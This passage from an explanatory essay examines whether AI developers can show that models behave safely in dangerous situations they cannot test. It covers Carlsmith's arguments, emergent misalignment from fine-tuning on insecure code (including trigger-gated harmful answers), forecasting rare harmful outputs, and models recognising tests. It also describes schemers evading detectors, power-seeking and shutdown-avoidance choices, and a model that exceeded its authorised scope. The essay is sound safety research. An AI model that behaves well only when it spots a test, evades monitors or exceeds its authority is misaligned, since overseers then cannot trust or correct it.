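The framework still has advantages. Engineers can examine and test a world model separately from the AI system, and a model built on well-established physics may deserve more trust than the system's own behaviour. The model can also predict a range of possible outcomes instead of just one. Once the system is in use, engineers can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler controller if the two diverge. These measures are most convincing for machines such as drones and power stations.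 A world model for a system that advises millions of people would have to predict how those people respond, and if developers trained that model on data, they would again have to show that it generalises.

### Inspection and unseen inputs

Inspecting a model can justify claims about unseen inputs if the claims follow from its parameters alone. If a logistic regression gives a feature a coefficient of zero, that feature will never affect its output. In a deep network, an input can affect the output by many routes, and a researcher has to account for all of them. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest of a few numbers, using their understanding of how the transformers do it. Better understanding gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds, but small unexplained parts of the calculation added up and became a serious difficulty.

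Nobody has a comparable account of a large language model. Researchers can identify internal features and show that changing them changes the output, but they usually test this on a sample of inputs, and the same feature might have a different effect on others. Their descriptions of the model are also approximate and may omit the mechanism that matters. If researchers find a mechanism that reverses the answer when the corner is yellow, they can confirm it by changing the corner, but such a mechanism could also exist without their methods detecting it.

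Inspection can nevertheless provide evidence about rules that no test can trigger, such as "lie once you are in control". Suppose we give such a rule a probability of 10%. Researchers plant similar rules in a set of networks, and their method detects 95% of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of networks without one. If the method finds nothing in our model, the probability falls to about 0.6% by Bayes' rule. As with planted faults in a severe test, this assumes that rules learned in ordinary training are as easy to detect as planted ones, and researchers can check that only if they have examples of rules learned in ordinary training.

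## Language models whose dangerous cases cannot be tried out

Researchers cannot wait to see whether a model follows a rule such as "lie once you are in control", because the first instance could be a disaster. A hospital can retrain a classifier that fails on new scans, but after some failures of a much more capable system, nobody would be able to retrain it. In his essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

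### The argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith uses "input" for the whole situation in which a system acts, including the options open to it. In a talk in September 2025, Carlsmith defined a dangerous input as one where some option has a non-trivial chance of disempowering all of humanity. Every other input counts as safe, however badly the system behaves on it. The argument then runs as follows:

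1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will at some point receive dangerous inputs.
2. Unless something outside the system blocks the dangerous options, safety depends on the system rejecting them.
3. Nobody can test directly whether it will, because a real test would carry the very risk in question.
4. If the system takes such an option and succeeds, nobody can retrain it and try again.
5. Developers therefore have to train and test on safe inputs, and safe behaviour has to carry over to the dangerous ones the first time.

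Carlsmith acknowledges that many people reject the first premise, and asks them to assume it when judging the rest. He adds that each new system and each new kind of opportunity requires another leap, although one success is some evidence that the next will succeed.

He doesn't think these premises alone make the problem very hard. People can be confident that a friend would not shoot them, even if he has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. The system also has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every one that somebody could invent. But people know their friends well, and the engineers had rehearsed much of the landing. Carlsmith lists five things that make AI systems harder:

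- Developers may be unable to tell whether a system behaves well even on safe inputs, for example when it takes a large number of complicated actions in a field they do not understand. If they reward lies that they fail to notice, training may make the system more dishonest.
- They may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to remove it, as with jailbreaks today.
- Some inputs would be harmless to test, but nobody can produce them. Developers cannot show a system a world in which somebody really has cured cancer.
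- The system may work against the tests, by behaving well now in order to gain access to dangerous options later. Nuclear engineers do not have this problem with reactors.
- Nobody understands in much detail how these systems work inside, and superhuman ones might use concepts that people cannot follow.

Greater capability also reduces the supply of safe inputs. Even a long conversation with an extremely manipulative system might be dangerous.

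### Why Carlsmith thinks the problem is tractable

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, divides a solution into four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it is not behaving well there in order to mislead its developers.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over between different safe inputs, until there are good grounds for expecting it to follow instructions on the dangerous ones too.
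4. Write instructions that rule out seizing power and similar acts.

He considers the last step comparatively easy, since sabotage or an attempted takeover would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions. He worries most about the second step, because a competent schemer behaves just like a safe system.

He illustrates the third step with American football fans. Suppose a system has a button that gives it more computing power, which would help with many tasks, and developers train it not to press the button. They have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins. They could exclude fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills from training, and check each time whether the system still avoids pressing the button. If it does, and it is not trying to mislead anyone, there is no special reason to expect it to behave differently with Dolphins fans.

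This is the leave-one-domain-out method, and it is convincing here because Dolphins fans are much like other fans. Carlsmith concedes that real power may differ from every change that developers can test in advance. Even if a system passed tests with a hundred kinds of audience, its developers would never have observed it in a situation where it could have taken over.

Carlsmith also relies on how much evidence developers can gather. Experiments on people are slow, expensive and rightly limited by ethics, but developers can run a model on a huge variety of inputs, change its training and run it again, with other AI systems doing much of the work. Carlsmith thinks people might come to trust a roughly human-level system to refuse a chance at world domination more than they would trust a human being. He recognises that this is a low standard, because he would not give a human being that chance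 either.

Dangerous inputs can come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose a system can do harm only because its overseers check a small random share of its tasks, and no one, including the system, can tell in advance which tasks will be checked. The checked tasks are then a random sample of all the tasks, so ordinary statistics apply. But when the stakes are high, the sample may need to be very large. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 checked tasks without a fault are still consistent with a fault rate of 0.03%, or about 300 faults in a million unchecked tasks.

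### The case that the gap is too wide

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a report from 2024, argues the opposite about systems that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows the steps of such a project beforehand, so people have to specify it by its outcome, and the system has to be good enough at pursuing outcomes to get round obstacles that nobody predicted. It also has to learn new facts and skills, so its capabilities will change after the tests. Training that rewards outward behaviour also leaves many features of a system's goals undetermined. The report concludes that such a system would pursue unwanted goals by default, but not that a safe one is impossible.

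The point about open goals is close to the counting argument, and the same reply applies, that what matters is which goals training favours. The point about learning is harder to answer. Earlier tests are most convincing for a network whose weights never change. They don't give the same assurance about a system that keeps learning for months, and even a model with fixed weights may spend those months reading its own notes, which no tester has seen.

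Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Carlsmith reviews. They expect current methods to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn reward in training. They think today's systems only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent system would meet them constantly because it would be more intelligent and have more options.

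Carlsmith, who was about to start work at the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his reply, finds the strange drives plausible but argues that imperfect generalisation need not be catastrophic. Suppose one system refuses dangerous options out of honesty, and another out of "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that gave the same answers in training. The second may still refuse the dangerous options it actually meets, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty agree about nearly every everyday case. He also argues that anyone who treats a chatbot's bad behaviour in a new situation as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier.

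Carlsmith compares instruction-following with recognising cats, which image classifiers do fairly well on unfamiliar photographs, though not in the way people do. This is limited reassurance, because ImageNet classifiers and tumour detectors lost a lot of accuracy on newly collected images. Carlsmith also wants far higher standards for a system that could destroy the world.

Much of the disagreement is over how different the dangerous cases will be from the tested ones. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to keep the difference small by increasing a system's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, and testing the improved system before giving it any. Yudkowsky and Soares focus on cases where a system becomes more capable at the same time as it gains dangerous options. Nobody can measure the difference beforehand, and even Carlsmith suspects that developers will never entirely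 avoid situations they haven't tested.

### Asking for help

A system that noticed it was in an unfamiliar situation could stop. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces and then finds a vase in the way. Its training data are equally consistent with breaking the vase and leaving it intact, so the robot should ask what to do.

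Plaut and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, where the moved coin had exposed goal misgeneralisation. At any step, the agent could hand the rest of the level to a mentor. Two simple rules worked best: handing over when the probability of the agent's preferred action fell below a threshold, and handing over with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. Plaut and colleagues suspect that a small coin in a new place is too subtle a change for these methods to detect.

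The rule of asking at every step worked because an agent that ran past the coin did no harm and still had plenty of time to ask for help. With a dangerous option, the harm could come before the agent asks. Plaut also accepts that a misaligned system would avoid asking for help, so he proposes the method as part of training, not as an alarm.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Predicting a model's behaviour on untested inputs requires knowing how training generalises, and one experiment showed how poorly researchers understood this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further on a narrow task. They used 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user. The resulting models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that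 AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model. It did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational control suggests that flaws in the code alone do not cause the effect, and that it matters whether the assistant appears to be deceiving the user.

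Before publication, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results, which were on the list, as highly surprising. Experts would therefore probably have been willing to certify that training on insecure code would affect little besides code.

In another experiment, the training answers were flawed only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model then gave harmful answers on other subjects, but only when the trigger was present. It would have seemed normal to a tester who did not use the trigger.

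Later work has found the effect with other data:

| Fine-tuning data | Answers scored | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1,344 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 1,344 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 1,344 | 27.3% |
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 5.9% |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 4.5% |

The first three rows come from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which used 168 questions from outside the subject of the training data. The other two come from *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), which used eight of Betley and colleagues' questions. In the second paper, another language model scored each answer out of 100 for coherence and alignment, and answers above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. Because the two papers used different questions, their results are only roughly comparable.

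The preference data contained nothing malicious, yet the rates are close to the 4.0% that another study found after training on malicious code. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that malicious content caused the change, and removing malicious examples from the training data might not prevent the problem.

### Predicting the next surprise

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. That could explain why harmless data sometimes has a similar effect, but it does not by itself explain why the educational framing prevented the original effect.

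A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such an isolated change by varying the learning schedule for one narrow task. Among runs that learned the task equally well or better, they found no strong case of better behaviour outside it. The search was limited, but it suggests an inductive bias towards changing the model's behaviour broadly.

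They also compared the models' internal activity before and after training. The changes on the training prompts resembled those on the evaluation questions, especially where the two already produced overlapping activity. If researchers can measure that overlap before training, they might be able to tell which other subjects are at risk.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also points to a common change. The researchers measured how fine-tuning changed the relative probability of fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned. In a separate validation set of ten pairs, the misaligned answer became relatively more likely in nine for each of the three models. All of these answers came from the model trained on medical data, yet the finance and sports models shifted by about as much. Ten pairs is a very small sample, but the agreement suggests that studying one training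 dataset may help researchers predict the effects of another.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests such predictions with 17 models, 32 sets of fine-tuning data and 16 types of failure. For each combination, a forecaster estimates the probability that training will significantly increase that type of failure. The researchers compare the estimate with the fine-tuned model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecaster performed well above chance without access to the model, and it could help developers choose their training data.

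This is a real forecast of generalisation, made before the outcome was observed. However, beating chance is a low standard for a certificate, and statistical significance does not show how large an increase in a failure is. The list of failures also comes from earlier research. A similar list from 2024 would probably have omitted the harmful answers on unrelated subjects that models can give after training on insecure code.

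### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A company also has to consider failures that are too rare to appear in any test it could practically run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a few hundred prompts by getting more information from each prompt.

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary. It may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and still have a small chance of complying. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They estimate it by running the prompt many times, or calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. The method then has four steps:

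1. Measure p for each test prompt, using prompts from the same source as those expected in use.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the rarer prompts that will occur in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. On this assumption, −ln p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that testers measure the first two rows below, in which the exponent of p falls from 6 to 4, or by a third. The other rows follow:

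| Prompts at least this risky | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

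They also wrote 100,000 different system prompts and tested how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in cases where no tested prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, and those are the cases in which a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently when it has to act.

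Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

These forecasts are useful, but they are too low a third of the time, so they don't set an upper limit on the risk. The experiments covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use involves six. Jones and colleagues also assume that the prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts, although attackers adapt to a model's refusals. That assumption excludes the cases that matter for Carlsmith's problem, because if no test prompt gives the model a real chance to take over, the ten highest scores contain no information about what it would do if it had that chance.

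### Tests that a model recognises

Testers can try to stage a dangerous situation in which the model's power is fake. This works only if the model treats the situation as real. Otherwise, being in a test is a feature like the corner pixel, and more tests add no evidence about how the model would act with real power.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 20.6% of tests, the measured rate will be about 0.8%, a small error. But recognition is unlikely to be random. A staged chance to take over the world may be much easier to spot than an ordinary request, and if the model recognises every such scene,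 it will behave perfectly in those tests whatever it would do with a real chance. One training run doesn't establish a general trend, and a model that recognises a test isn't necessarily scheming.

Carlsmith thinks that convincing fake opportunities would do much to solve his problem, but he doesn't rely on them because a system more intelligent than its testers may recognise them as fake. He suggests that researchers might instead alter a model's internal activity so that it mistakes a staged situation for a real one, or add random noise to its internal numerical values and see whether hidden tendencies appear.

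Using a detector can also make it less reliable. Suppose half of all training runs produce a schemer, and a detector catches 90% of schemers without false alarms. If the developer discards every flagged model and trains a new one by the same method, the first to pass has about a 9% chance of being a schemer. If the developer instead trains a flagged model until the detector no longer flags it, the model may learn to avoid detection, and the 90% figure no longer applies. Carlsmith recommends keeping some detection methods out of training for this reason, though repeatedly discarding flagged models can also weaken these methods, more slowly.

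### Safety cases and gradual release

Since nobody can remove these doubts, some developers have begun to write them down in safety cases. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose, with the evidence and assumptions it depends on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to the training process, before there is a finished model to release.

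A safety case certifies that a model is safe only if certain assumptions hold, and its main advantage is that critics can challenge each assumption separately. For example, if it assumes that a model cannot distinguish tests from real use, a measured rise in how often the model recognises tests weakens that part of the argument. But a stated assumption can still be false, and a safety case can omit an important one.

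Developers can also release a model in stages, first to a small group and then to more people if nothing goes wrong. Each stage supplies prompts from real users, which are better evidence about the next stage than prompts invented by testers. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method during such a release, tracking the highest elicitation probability so far to measure how close the model is to failure. If each stage is ten times the size of the last, the extrapolation stays within the range they tested. Later users may still behave differently from early ones, and the approach requires that people can recover from the first serious failure.

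OpenAI found problems with one model in testing and with another in use. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long tasks whose problems appeared when the company used it internally.

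The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra needed little extrapolation, because the model exceeded its authority in a test, and that was enough to disprove the claim that it never does so. If it had passed, OpenAI would still have had to argue that it would behave as well in use. The long-horizon model's problems appeared in use, while OpenAI was the only user. Internal use leaves room for mistakes because a company can withdraw the model and correct it, provided that the model cannot prevent this.
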